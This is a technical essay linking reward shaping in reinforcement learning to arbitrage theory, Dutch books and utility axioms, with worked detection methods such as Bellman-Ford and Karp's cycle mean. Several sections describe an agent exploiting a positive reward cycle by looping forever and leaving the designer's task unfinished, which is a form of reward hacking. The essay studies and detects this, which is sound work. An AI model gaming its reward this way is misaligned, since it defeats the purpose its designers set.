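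Work on average reward often assumes that every policy settles into one long-run pattern wherever it starts, as Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) do in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. This argument doesn't need that assumption. Without it, the best gain can depend on the starting state, and *On reachability of Markov chains* (2018) uses a larger linear program to find the best gain for each state. A single ρ is enough here because the theorem only concerns the highest gain across all starting states. The designer can leave out states that the agent can never reach, since a profitable policy there does no harm.

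The equation r(s, a) = E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) is the counterpart of the law of one price. It has a solution exactly when every balanced set of weights gives zero total reward, including sets with negative weights. A negative weight is like taking an action backwards. A shaping reward that satisfies the equation preserves the optimal policies for the given transition probabilities, because it has the same expected value as potential-based shaping. For example, the earlier bonus of 5 for heads has an expected value of 2.5 if the coin is fair, so a potential that rises by 2.5 at the toss has the same effect on average.

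With a discount factor below 1, the corresponding inequality always has a solution, as it does when transitions are known, so only the undiscounted version tests for a positive gain.

### Why the agent can't expect to get richer

The condition on Φ has a direct financial reading. Since a state's price is −Φ(s), we can define the agent's wealth at time t as the reward it has collected plus the price of its current state:

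Wₜ = total reward so far − Φ(sₜ).

Taking action a in state s changes wealth W by r(s, a) − E[Φ(s′)] + Φ(s) on average, which is zero or less by the inequality. W is therefore a supermartingale under every policy, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current value. If the inequality holds with equality for every action, W is a martingale, and no policy gains or loses wealth on average.

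The expected fall in wealth is the slack, now averaged over the possible next states:

slack = E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) − r(s, a).

A policy's gain is minus its average slack, because the potentials cancel in the long run. When the best gain is zero, a policy that achieves it must therefore have zero slack on every action it keeps using. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) calls the same quantity "Bellman slack" in tasks with a fixed number of steps.

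The total reward the agent can collect is also limited. Suppose that from any state it can reach any other in D steps on average, with an expected loss of at most c per step. Summing the inequality along the way shows that no two potentials can differ by more than cD, so the expected total reward can't exceed cD either. If it could, the agent could collect the reward, return to where it started with a smaller expected loss, and repeat the process for an expected gain each time. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound of this kind to limit how much an agent can earn when rewards and transition probabilities drift over time.

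Dybvig (2021), in *FTAP, valuation, and the one-shot approach*, also shows that the absence of arbitrage is equivalent to the existence of an optimal choice for some hypothetical agent who prefers more to less. If there were an arbitrage, such an agent could always do better by adding more of it. Similarly, when rewards are undiscounted, the expected total reward of a policy with positive gain grows without limit the longer it runs, whereas if Φ exists, the expected total is bounded above.

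### A loop that depends on luck

A task with two states, X and Y, shows why the gain must replace the cycle sum. In X, the only action gives a reward of 3 and leads to X or Y with equal probability. In Y, the only action gives a reward of −4 and returns the agent to X.

In the long run, the agent spends two thirds of its time in X and one third in Y, so the gain is

2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 4 = 2/3.

No potential can satisfy both inequalities. The one for X is 3 ≤ ½[Φ(Y) − Φ(X)], so Φ(Y) must exceed Φ(X) by at least 6. The one for Y is −4 ≤ Φ(X) − Φ(Y), so Φ(Y) can exceed Φ(X) by at most 4.

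Raising the cost of returning from Y removes the contradiction:

| Cost of Y→X | Gain | Possible values of Φ(Y) − Φ(X) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2/3 | None |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | −1/3 | 6 to 7 |

With a cost of 6, the step X→X is still a positive cycle with a sum of 3, but the agent can't choose to repeat it. Each time the agent is in X, it has an even chance of staying there and earning 3 or of going through Y and losing 3 in total. These outcomes average to zero, so the agent makes no lasting profit. Starting from X, the expected total reward is 3 after one step and 1.5 after two, then settles towards 2.

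The dual program also measures how far a task is from having consistent prices. When the penalty for leaving Y is 4, the smallest possible ρ is 2/3. If the designer subtracted 2/3 from the reward on every step, the reward in X would fall to 7/3 and the penalty for leaving Y would rise to 14/3. A potential difference of 14/3 would then satisfy both inequalities with equality.

If no loop has a positive sum, no policy can have a positive gain, even with random transitions. Any long path splits into loops and a leftover piece that visits no state twice. The loops contribute zero or less, and the leftover piece has bounded reward, so its contribution per step shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. Requiring that no loop has a positive sum is therefore enough to rule out positive gain, but it is stricter than necessary because it would reject the X–Y task at every value of the cost.

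### What corresponds to what

| Market | Learning task | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| An asset has a price | A state has the price −Φ | Yes |
| Either an arbitrage or consistent prices exist, never both | Either a policy with positive gain or a suitable Φ exists, never both | Yes |
| Law of one price | r(s, a) = E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) | Yes |
| We solve for the risk-neutral probabilities | The environment fixes the transition probabilities | No |
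| Traders can reverse trades if there are no costs or bans | Agents generally can't reverse their trajectories | Only for markets with costs or bans |
| Traders can enlarge a trade | Agents can only repeat a loop | Partly |
| Trading erodes an arbitrage | Nothing erodes a reward cycle | No |
| An arbitrage never loses | A positive gain is an average | Only if each action has one known result |

In the linear program for the gain, the probability distribution μ describes how often a policy takes each action. If the average reward under μ is positive, the policy is profitable. This makes μ different from a risk-neutral measure, whose existence proves that there is no arbitrage. In a learning task, the potential provides that proof, and the transition probabilities are given as part of the task.

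Treating the chance of moving from X to Y as unknown gives something like a risk-neutral probability for the X–Y task. With a penalty of 4, both inequalities have a solution if this chance is at least 3/4. At exactly 3/4, the gain is zero and Φ(Y) − Φ(X) = 4. But if the real chance is 1/2, the agent still has a gain of 2/3. The value of 3/4 would matter to a designer who didn't trust the estimate of 1/2. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies tasks in which the transition probabilities are the worst ones for the agent from a permitted set. The probabilities are then part of the solution, as they are in finance. If any chance were permitted in the X–Y task, the worst for the agent would be 1, and the gain would be −1/2.

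The difference in reversibility is easier to handle, because finance has theorems for one-way trades. If traders can buy stocks but not sell them short, they can multiply a position by any positive number but cannot always reverse it, so the possible profits form a cone instead of a linear space. Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, in *Two Versions of the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, state the general condition that a cone requires expected profit only to be zero or less under some equivalent measure, while a linear space requires it to be exactly zero. Zhang and Yang prove the version for short-sale bans with finitely many outcomes, and *The fundamental theorem of asset pricing, the hedging problem and maximal claims* (2010) proves one for continuous trading. In both, asset prices are supermartingales instead of martingales.

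If short selling is banned, a stock that pays 12 or 9 could therefore cost 13 without creating an arbitrage. The stock is overpriced, but nobody can profit by selling it short. A loop with a negative total reward is similar, since the agent would profit only by going round it backwards.

One-way trading also allows a wider range of prices. Zhang and Yang calculated how much money a trader would need to cover an option to sell the S&P 500 index in every modelled outcome. Across 317 monthly dates from 2000 to 2026, a ban on short sales raised the average cost from 3.6 to 13.6 per cent of the index. The cost of covering an option to buy stayed at 3.9 per cent, because covering it never requires a short sale.

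If quoted prices hold for trades of any size, a trader can make a profitable trade a thousand times larger today, while an agent has to go round a loop a thousand times. Each lap takes time, so a deadline limits how much the agent can earn from the loop in a way that it doesn't limit the trader.

Arbitrage opportunities in markets usually don't last long. In an example from Schachermayer, a dollar costs 1 euro in New York but only 0.999 euros in Paris. Traders buy as many dollars as they can in Paris and sell them in New York, which pushes the two prices together until the profit disappears. A reward cycle, by contrast, gives the agent the same reward every time it repeats the cycle.

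The theorems exclude different things because arbitrage is a sure profit, while gain is an average one. The absence of arbitrage therefore doesn't rule out a positive gain. Suppose an agent's reward is its profit from borrowing 10 each day to buy a new share that pays 12 or 9 with even odds. Buying every day has a gain of 0.5, although the market has no arbitrage.

The X–Y task with a cost of 4 presents the same kind of bet. Between one visit to X and the next, the agent earns 3 or loses 1 with equal probability. The chance of a net loss is 50 per cent after one return to X, about 5 per cent after ten and less than one in a million after a hundred. A cautious trader might decline the first few rounds, but a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises expected reward and ignores risk, so it takes the bet because it profits on average.

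## Is a positive reward cycle the same as a money pump?

A positive reward cycle has the same arithmetic as a money pump, but the agent going round the loop gains reward on every lap instead of losing money. The designer is closer to being the victim, though only if the rewards for each step are meant to measure how much each state is worth.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

Suppose a shopper prefers a pear to an apple, a plum to a pear, and an apple to a plum, and will pay 10 cents for each swap. The shopper starts with an apple, swaps it for a pear, then a plum, then an apple again, and is 30 cents poorer. The shopper's circular preferences allow this money pump, a series of trades that each look like an improvement but together leave the person worse off.

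A Dutch book does the same with bets. Suppose a bettor thinks a grey horse and a bay horse each have a 0.4 chance of winning a race, but that the chance of either winning is 0.6. Only one horse can win, so the last figure should be 0.8. The bettor would consider it fair to pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the grey wins, to pay 40 cents for a similar ticket on the bay, and to sell for 60 cents a ticket that pays 1 dollar if either wins. If a bookmaker makes all three deals, the bettor pays 80 cents and receives 60. The bettor loses those 20 cents whatever happens in the race, because if the grey or the bay wins, the bettor collects a dollar on one ticket and owes a dollar on another, and if neither wins, no ticket pays.

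The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that betting odds violating the axioms of probability always allow a Dutch book. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that odds obeying the axioms never allow one, with some restrictions on the bets. The bettor's loss is only potential, however, because a bookmaker who took the opposite side of all three bets would give the bettor a sure gain of 20 cents.

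### From circular preferences to expected values

The money pump and Dutch book arguments are both used to defend expected utility theory, in which an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility. The money pump argument supports having consistent utilities, and the Dutch book argument supports weighting them by probabilities. Neither gives a reason to take a weighted average at all. John Wentworth argued in 2019 that the fundamental theorem of asset pricing provides that reason, because under the theorem either a market has an arbitrage or every price is a weighted sum of the asset's values in the possible outcomes.

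Wentworth's informal proof counts equations and unknowns. Suppose there are N assets and M outcomes. A trader looking for an arbitrage chooses N holdings to satisfy M + 1 equations, one for the payoff in each outcome and one for the cost today. Someone looking for weights chooses M numbers to satisfy N equations, one for each asset. A system of equations generally has a solution if it has at least as many unknowns as equations, so there should be an arbitrage if N is greater than M, and weights otherwise. He acknowledges that special cases need more careful linear algebra. He also acknowledges that the weights might be negative or not add up to 1, a problem he leaves to the Dutch book argument.

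Counting equations establishes only something like the law of one price, which is less than the theorem proves. The earlier stock that costs 10 and pays 12 or 11, for example, has weights of −1 and 2, but it still allows an arbitrage.

The Dutch book argument does fill the gap in this example. A trader who borrows 11 and buys the share will, after repaying the loan, have 1 left if the share pays 12 and nothing if it pays 11. This is equivalent to a ticket that pays 1 in the first outcome, and it costs 10 − 11 = −1. A weight of −1 therefore means that the trader receives a dollar for accepting a ticket that can't lose money.

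A commenter objected to the first part of Wentworth's argument. In the standard theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, preferences must satisfy four axioms before they can be described by expected utility:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
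- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Ruling out circular preferences therefore isn't enough. Wentworth replied that he was making a smaller claim, about finitely many outcomes with no uncertainty. Independence and continuity don't apply there because they concern gambles. If some preferences are missing, at least one suitable utility function still exists, and there may be several.

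The reply is correct, but utilities of this kind only rank the outcomes. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as 1, 2 and 100. Their averages don't yet mean anything, so the argument needs a further step.

### Coherence is weaker than the absence of arbitrage

The Dutch book argument still doesn't establish the fundamental theorem. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called prices for bets coherent if no finite combination of the bets guarantees a loss of more than some fixed positive amount. In *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, Maggis (2023) regards de Finetti's 1931 work as the origin of arbitrage theory.

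*The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2006) compares coherence with the absence of arbitrage. Incoherent prices always allow an arbitrage, but coherent prices can allow one too. This is because coherence only guarantees that each outcome's weight is zero or more, while the absence of arbitrage requires a positive weight on every outcome that traders don't dismiss as negligible.

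Three versions of the stock, each costing 10, show the difference:

| The stock pays | Weights | Coherent? | Free of arbitrage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 9 | 1/3 and 2/3 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 or 10 | 0 and 1 | Yes | No |
| 12 or 11 | −1 and 2 | No | No |

In the second version, a trader who borrows 10 to buy the share gains either 2 or nothing. This is an arbitrage, but it isn't a Dutch book because the other side might lose nothing.

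With finitely many outcomes, we could remove the disagreement by treating outcomes with zero weight as negligible. This doesn't always work with infinitely many. Schervish and colleagues give the example of an asset that costs nothing and pays 1/n in outcome n. It pays something in every outcome, so it is an arbitrage whichever outcomes we treat as negligible. But the payment approaches zero as n grows, so there is no fixed positive amount that the seller is sure to lose, and the price of zero is coherent. Maggis shows that coherence rules out only "uniformly strong" arbitrage, a gain that exceeds some fixed positive amount in every outcome.

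A positive reward cycle in which every move has a known result is a Dutch book, because each lap yields the same positive total reward. A loop that never loses reward and has some chance of earning 1 is an arbitrage but not a Dutch book, because the reward isn't guaranteed. A policy that keeps repeating either loop has a positive gain, so the test for positive gain detects both.

### Who loses in a reward cycle?

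After twelve laps of the three-state loop with bonuses of 2, the agent is back at A with a reward of 12, and reward is the only thing it is trained to maximise. The shopper in the money pump also returns to the start, but with less money.

Its preferences aren't circular either, provided that we describe them as preferences over histories instead of states. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define a history as the sequence of everything an agent has observed and done. If preferences over histories, including gambles between them, satisfy the four axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). The reward for a further step t can then be the change in utility,

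u(h followed by t) − u(h),

and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, up to a constant.

This reward may depend on everything that came before. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Without discounting, this axiom requires that the agent not care which of two equally likely histories begins with an extra step. The three-state task satisfies it because a given step adds the same reward to any history.

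For an agent that learns from R + F, the utility of a history is its total reward, which rises with every lap of the cycle. The agent's preferences over histories can't be circular, because it ranks them by a single number. Each lap returns it to the same state with a longer history. *a confusion about preference orderings* makes this point about an agent that is content to go from A to B to C forever. Such an agent may like that history of the world, and it would be rational even if it paid for every lap.

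Circling forever has no finite total reward, but we can still compare it with leaving. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if its expected total reward is higher from some step onwards. By this rule, circling forever beats exiting after any fixed number of laps.

The agent's preferences are not path-oblivious. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) calls preferences path-oblivious if only the starting and final states matter. This holds in chess and tennis but not in gymnastics or diving, where judges score how the athlete performs. If some state leads to all the others, path-oblivious preferences that satisfy the four axioms are exactly those with a utility of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Under such a utility, a lap from A back to A is worth the same as doing nothing.

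An agent that gets a reward of 1 per lap isn't path-oblivious, but this doesn't make it irrational. Its preferences still satisfy the four axioms and additivity, the weaker condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh require for ordinary rewards. The original task isn't path-oblivious either, since each lap gives a reward of −3.

However, if the designer means the bonuses to measure changes in what states are worth, then B is worth 2 more than A, C is worth 2 more than B, and A is worth the same as C. That makes A worth 4 more than itself. This is the shopper's mistake, since the designer gives bonuses of 2, 2 and 0 for a return to the start. After twelve laps, the designer has given 48 in bonuses for a task reward of −36.

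The bonuses are only numbers, so the designer loses no money, but the training is wasted and the task is left unfinished. A person with inconsistent beliefs might rely on never meeting a clever bookmaker, but the designer has no similar protection, because training searches for the highest total reward and can find a loop that keeps adding to it.

The designer may also have meant the bonuses as incentives, rather than as claims about value. A company that pays a driver for each delivery isn't claiming that the depot becomes more valuable every time the van returns. In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues consider a third possibility, that a reward is a message about whether an action was right. A child who gets candy for using the toilet might conclude that this is the correct thing to do, or that it is a good way to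 get candy.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* tested the two interpretations with a virtual animal-training task. People gave feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and on a learner's actions over time in the other. In both, their feedback fitted the message interpretation better than the assumption that the learner was trying to maximise reward. A teacher who praises every correct step isn't being inconsistent, even if the steps form a loop, but the loop becomes a problem when the learner adds up the praise.

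### Slack and incomplete preferences

A designer's rewards can also be free of positive cycles without fixing the exact worth of each state. Philosophers discuss a similar case, called incomplete preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the extra dollar doesn't settle the choice, the person has a "preferential gap", which violates the completeness axiom.

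Slack creates gaps of this kind. With shaping rewards of 2, 2 and −5 around the three-state loop, the potential of B can be anywhere from 2 to 3 above that of A. If we treat the rewards as the designer's prices for exchanging states, the designer pays 2 to go from A to B and receives a net 3 to return through C (paying 2 and receiving 5). The designer would refuse the exchange in either direction at a price of 2.50, and also at 2.60.

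Wentworth had earlier proposed that incomplete preferences without cycles work like a committee in which each member has a utility function and a trade happens only if no member objects. Slack fits the same model, with one member for each possible potential. Summing the one-way inequality along any route from s to t shows that the total of F can't exceed Φ(t) − Φ(s) for any member. If s leads to every other state, the potential built from the largest totals starting at s makes this an equality for the best route. The most the designer will pay to get from s to t is therefore the lowest value any member puts on the exchange. At 2.50, the member with Φ(B) = 2 vetoes the move to B, and the member with Φ(B) = 3 vetoes the return.

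Only these prices for states have gaps. The agent's preferences over histories are complete, because every history has a single total of R + F.

Thornley disputes the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. He argues that no theorem proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't concern dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem, which does, assumes complete and transitive preferences.

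One money pump targets preferential gaps. The person with the egg and an extra dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar worse off. But their preferences don't require them to make either swap. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences if it has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead.

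A commenter responded with a theorem about an agent that names the amount it would pay to switch from any possible world to any other. If these amounts never add up to more than zero over a round trip, an agent that would pay to switch from world A to B and from B to C must demand payment to switch from C back to A. Thornley replied that this only rules out cycles.

The commenter's assumption is the same as the condition on directed cycles in the one-way price theorem, with payments in place of shaping rewards. The theorem therefore gives the stronger conclusion that we can assign each world i a worth u(i) such that the agent never pays more than u(j) − u(i) to go from i to j. But the agent's preferences can still be incomplete, because an agent that would pay 2 to switch and demand 3 to switch back can't be money-pumped. The theorem also doesn't cover gambles, so it can't establish expected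 utility.

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether gaps are harmless. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They receive random offers to replace their current pizza, and either can veto a replacement. Wentworth vetoes replacing mushroom with anchovy, and Lorell vetoes replacing anchovy with pepperoni.

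Before the offers arrive, they could agree to give up these vetoes with probabilities chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They would then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such a committee has a reason to bargain its way to a single utility function. They present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points, including the assumption that both members expect the same offers.

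This doesn't directly contradict Thornley, whose agent knows the offers in advance. An agent with gaps can avoid a sure loss and still miss a gain that it could expect on average. *Let's look for coherence theorems* formalises the claim that any strategy which doesn't maximise utility could be strictly improved, and proves that it is false in general.

A designer could complete the preferences by choosing one potential and removing all the slack. This would help in the two-route task by restoring the better route, but it would do harm in the version of the three-state task where R itself gives a reward of 1 per lap. There, only the slack on C→A stops the agent from circling.

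## How can positive reward cycles be detected, and what does each test prove?

If the designer knows every state and every move, a standard shortest-path algorithm can determine whether a positive reward cycle exists. It returns either such a cycle or a potential that rules them all out. Other tests check whether a shaping reward has the potential-based form, but one of them can pass a reward that traps the agent. When the designer has seen only some of the moves, any positive cycle found in the data is real, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exists, because a cycle may use unseen moves.

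### Bellman-Ford on the three-state loop

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the paths with the lowest total weight, so we first turn rewards into weights by reversing their signs. Under R + F with bonuses of 2, the weights are −1 for A→B, −1 for B→C, 1 for C→A and −9 for the exit C→G. The weights of a lap add up to −1, so the positive reward cycle has become a negative weight cycle.

*Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) describes the algorithm as a series of passes. Let D(i, v) be the lowest cost of any walk of at most i moves that ends at v. The walk can start anywhere, which has the same effect as the root in the proof of the one-way price theorem, so D(0, v) is 0 for every v. Each pass checks every move u→v and lowers the value of v to the previous value of u plus the cost of the move if that sum is smaller.

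| Pass | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −9 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −11 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −11 |

With four states, a walk that never repeats a state has at most three moves. If there were no negative cycle, repeating a state could never lower a walk's total weight, so every value would be final after pass 3. B's value falls again in pass 4, which proves that a negative cycle exists. A fall in pass 3 would not prove this, because G's value also falls in that pass, simply due to the direct route A→B→C→G.

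To identify the loop, the program records which state caused each reduction. B's latest reduction came from A, A's came from C, and C's came from B. Following these records backwards gives the loop A→B→C→A. *Randomized Speedup of the Bellman-Ford Algorithm* (2011) notes that a cycle in the records always corresponds to a negative cycle in the network. In this example, the records form a cycle after pass 3, so a program that checks them after every pass can stop one pass early.

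With bonuses of 1 instead of 2, the costs are 0, 0, 1 and −9. G's value falls to −9 in the first pass, nothing changes in the second, and the algorithm stops. Reversing the signs of the final values gives potentials of 0 for A, B and C and 9 for G. Kováčová and colleagues point out that the same algorithm can check a market for arbitrage and for consistent prices.

### Two answers that anyone can check

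We can easily check either answer without trusting the program. If it returns a loop, we add up the rewards and check that the total is positive. If it returns potentials, we check that the reward on each move is at most Φ(s′) − Φ(s). By the one-way price theorem, exactly one of these answers exists for any finite task with known transitions and no discounting.

A reported loop may not be the only one or the worst, so a designer who repairs it has to run the test again. *Engineering Negative Cycle Canceling for Wind Farm Cabling* (2019), which applies the algorithm to cable layouts, found that it mostly reported short cycles even when long ones existed.

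Rounding can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the shaping rewards around a loop are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. They sum to zero, but standard computer arithmetic gives about 0.00000000000000006, which is positive. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 avoids the problem because small whole numbers have no rounding error. Whole numbers also leave a margin between safe and unsafe loops. *On the Communication Complexity of Maximum Matching and Negative-Weight Shortest Paths* (2026) uses the fact that a negative cycle with whole-number weights must total −1 or less, so the conditions on the potentials can be relaxed slightly and still have no solution exactly when a negative cycle exists.

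Bellman-Ford's running time is proportional to mn, where m is the number of moves and n is the number of states. For the 20 by 20 grid, 400 passes over 1,520 moves take at most 608,000 steps, which a computer can do easily. A task with a million states and four moves from each could take four trillion steps.

Faster algorithms exist for such cases. Khanna and Song (2026), in *An n²⁺ᵒ⁽¹⁾ Time Algorithm for Single-Source Negative Weight Shortest Paths*, write that Bellman-Ford was the fastest method for arbitrary real costs for decades, until a randomised algorithm beat it in 2024. Their randomised algorithm takes time close to n² for n states, which is nearly the best possible when most pairs of states have a direct move between them. Five months later, *Bellman-Ford in Almost-Linear Time* (2026) reported an almost-linear-time algorithm. For whole-number costs, the algorithm in *Faster Negative-Weight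 Shortest Paths and Directed Low-Diameter Decompositions* (2025) takes time nearly proportional to the number of moves and returns a negative cycle if there is one.

### How much a loop pays per step

Bellman-Ford detects whether a positive cycle exists, but it doesn't measure how much reward per step the best one gives. The usual measure is the cycle mean, which is the cycle sum divided by the number of steps. Under R + F, the three-state loop has a cycle sum of 1, so its cycle mean is 1/3. In a task with known transitions, the largest cycle mean is also the highest gain any policy can achieve.

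The largest cycle mean is the smallest penalty per step that removes every positive cycle. If the designer subtracts c from the reward on every step, a cycle with k steps and total reward S has a new total of S − kc, which is zero or less exactly when c is at least S/k. To leave no cycle positive, c must be at least the largest S/k. In the three-state loop, a penalty of 1/3 per step makes the total exactly zero.

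Richard Karp published a way to calculate this number in 1978. Fix a starting state, and let M(k, v) be the largest total reward on any walk of exactly k moves from there to v. If the start can reach all n states, the largest cycle mean is

max over v of min over k of [M(n, v) − M(k, v)]/(n − k),

where k runs from 0 to n − 1 and we skip any walks that don't exist. In the example, we can leave out G, which lies on no loop, so n is 3. Starting from A, a walk of three moves can only end at A, with a total of 1. The only shorter walk from A to A has no moves and a total of 0. The formula therefore gives (1 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. Like Bellman-Ford, Karp's method takes time proportional to mn.

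The cycle mean also measures how close a safe reward is to becoming unsafe. If the bonuses on A→B and B→C are both b, the cycle mean of R + F is (2b − 3)/3. It is −1/3 when b is 1 and becomes positive when b exceeds 1.5.

Penalizing every step is a crude repair because the penalty also applies outside the loop. It must be slightly more than 1/3, since at exactly 1/3 the agent is indifferent between exiting and making another lap. If one route to a goal takes nine more moves than another, it would then lose more than 3 in additional reward, which could change the agent's choice of route. Penalizing only C→A avoids this problem.

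### Policy iteration can be exponentially slow

Policy iteration finds the highest gain by improving a policy in rounds. Suppose we start with the policy that exits at C, which under R + F returns 11 from A, 10 from B and 9 from C. Going back to A from C would give −1 + 11 = 10, which is better than 9, so the algorithm switches to that action. The new policy circles forever with a gain of 1/3. No other change improves it, so the algorithm stops.

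In the standard version of policy iteration, due to Ronald Howard, each round picks the best-looking action in every state at once. In September 2026, Zhong and Ye proved in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of states, even if every action has only one possible result. Earlier exponential examples needed random transitions. In their construction for discounted rewards, the actions in certain states act as binary digits, and successive policies count upwards in binary. Each extra digit adds a fixed number of states but doubles the number of rounds.

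The result doesn't cover every variant. Dantzig's rule changes the action in only one state per round, the one with the largest improvement.

| Known transitions | Howard's version | Dantzig's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, any rewards | Exponential | Polynomial |
| Discounted, whole-number rewards from 0 to 88 | Faster than any polynomial | Polynomial |
| Average reward, any rewards | Exponential | Polynomial |
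| Average reward, small non-negative whole-number rewards | Polynomial | Polynomial |

The entries show worst-case growth in the number of rounds. For Howard's version, the discounted entries apply when the discount factor can vary with the task. If it is fixed at, say, 0.99, Howard's version is polynomial. The exponential construction for discounted rewards requires a discount factor that gets exponentially close to 1 as the number of states grows.

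A designer can therefore safely use Howard's version with average rewards to look for positive cycles if all the rewards are small whole numbers. The rewards can be negative, because adding the same constant to every reward raises every gain equally. For other rewards, Karp's method and Dantzig's rule have guarantees that Howard's version lacks. The new result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that policy iteration is slow on ordinary tasks.

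### Curl: comparing two-step paths

None of these methods tests for policy invariance. The two-route task with a penalty of 2 on A→B has no loops, so Bellman-Ford finds no positive cycle, even though the penalty changes the best route. To catch such cases, we need to test whether F is potential-based.

*Calculus on MDPs* gives a local test that compares pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end. It calls each pair a diamond and the difference between the two paths' discounted totals the curl, a term from vector calculus. Potential-based shaping always has zero curl. If F is bounded and the task is "diamond-complete", meaning that any two moves from the same state can lead on to a common state, zero curl also guarantees that the shaping is potential-based.

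The three-state task isn't diamond-complete. After C→A the agent must go to B, and after C→G it must stay at G, so these two moves never lead to a common state. No two different two-step paths in this task share both a start and an end, so the curl is zero for every shaping reward, including the bonuses that trap the agent.

If the agent can undo every move in one step, the task is diamond-complete, because any two moves can be followed by a return to the start. A grid has this property unless it contains a goal that ends the task. Losing the property matters for the naive bonus for moving right or down. With γ = 0.99, going right and then left earns 1, while going left and then right earns 0.99, so the curl is 0.01. No diamond away from the goal has a larger curl.

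The curl is small because the bonus equals a reward of 0.5 on every move, plus 0.5 for moving right or minus 0.5 for moving left. The directional part is an undiscounted potential difference, so it is nearly safe when γ is close to 1. The constant part would be harmless in an endless task, but in this grid it stops at the goal, which gives the agent a reason to stay away. Longer paths reveal the problem. From two squares to the left of the goal, going straight there and waiting for two steps earns 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. Going right, left, right and right takes the same four steps but earns about 2.95, so a small curl doesn't mean that the shaping is nearly safe.

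### Fitting a potential by least squares

Another approach is to find the potential that comes closest to explaining the shaping reward and see what is left over. The method of least squares chooses Φ to minimise the sum of

[F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)]²

over all moves. The quantity in brackets is the residual, and F is potential-based exactly when every residual is zero.

On the three-state loop with bonuses of 2, 2 and 0 and no discounting, the potential differences cancel for any Φ, so the three residuals must add up to 4. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, so the fit leaves a residual of 4/3 on each move. The corresponding potentials are 0 for A, 2/3 for B and 4/3 for C. The exit fits exactly if G has the same potential as C.

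*Calculus on MDPs* proves that every reward function on a finite set of transitions splits uniquely in this way, into a potential-based part and a "divergence-free" residual. Without discounting, divergence-free means that, for each state, the residuals on moves into it and the residuals on moves out of it have the same total. In the example, both totals are 4/3 at each state of the loop.

The fit also detects the penalty in the two-route task. It leaves residuals of −0.5 on A→B and B→G and 0.5 on A→D and D→G, so the totals for the two routes differ by 2. A harmless penalty of 2 on A→D would also leave residuals of this size. A non-zero residual proves that F is not potential-based, but not that F changes the best policy for the designer's task.

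Discounting with γ = 0.99 removes the residual from the loop taken alone, because its three moves give three equations with three unknown potentials, and these have an exact solution. A residual appears only when we include the exit and treat waiting at G as a move with no reward. The fit then leaves about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.34 on the moves of the loop, −0.01 on the exit and −1.00 on waiting at G. The residuals for circling and waiting differ by about 4/3 per step, which is the average bonus on the loop.

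### The same split applied to learning errors

Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026), in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*, apply a similar decomposition to temporal-difference errors, the amounts by which a learner's value estimates disagree from one step to the next:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A second neural network learns a potential u that explains as much of δ as possible, and the agent updates its values using only the explained part. The residual is a warning that the next reward and state may depend on something the agent can't observe.

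In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the states formed a ring. The residual fell to zero when the rewards came exactly from a potential, but settled at a positive value when the researchers changed the reward on one edge. They attribute this to the non-zero cycle sum, but that can't be the full explanation. On a one-way ring with γ below 1, every set of rewards has a potential that fits it exactly, as on the three-state loop. The agent could presumably make other moves on this ring as well.

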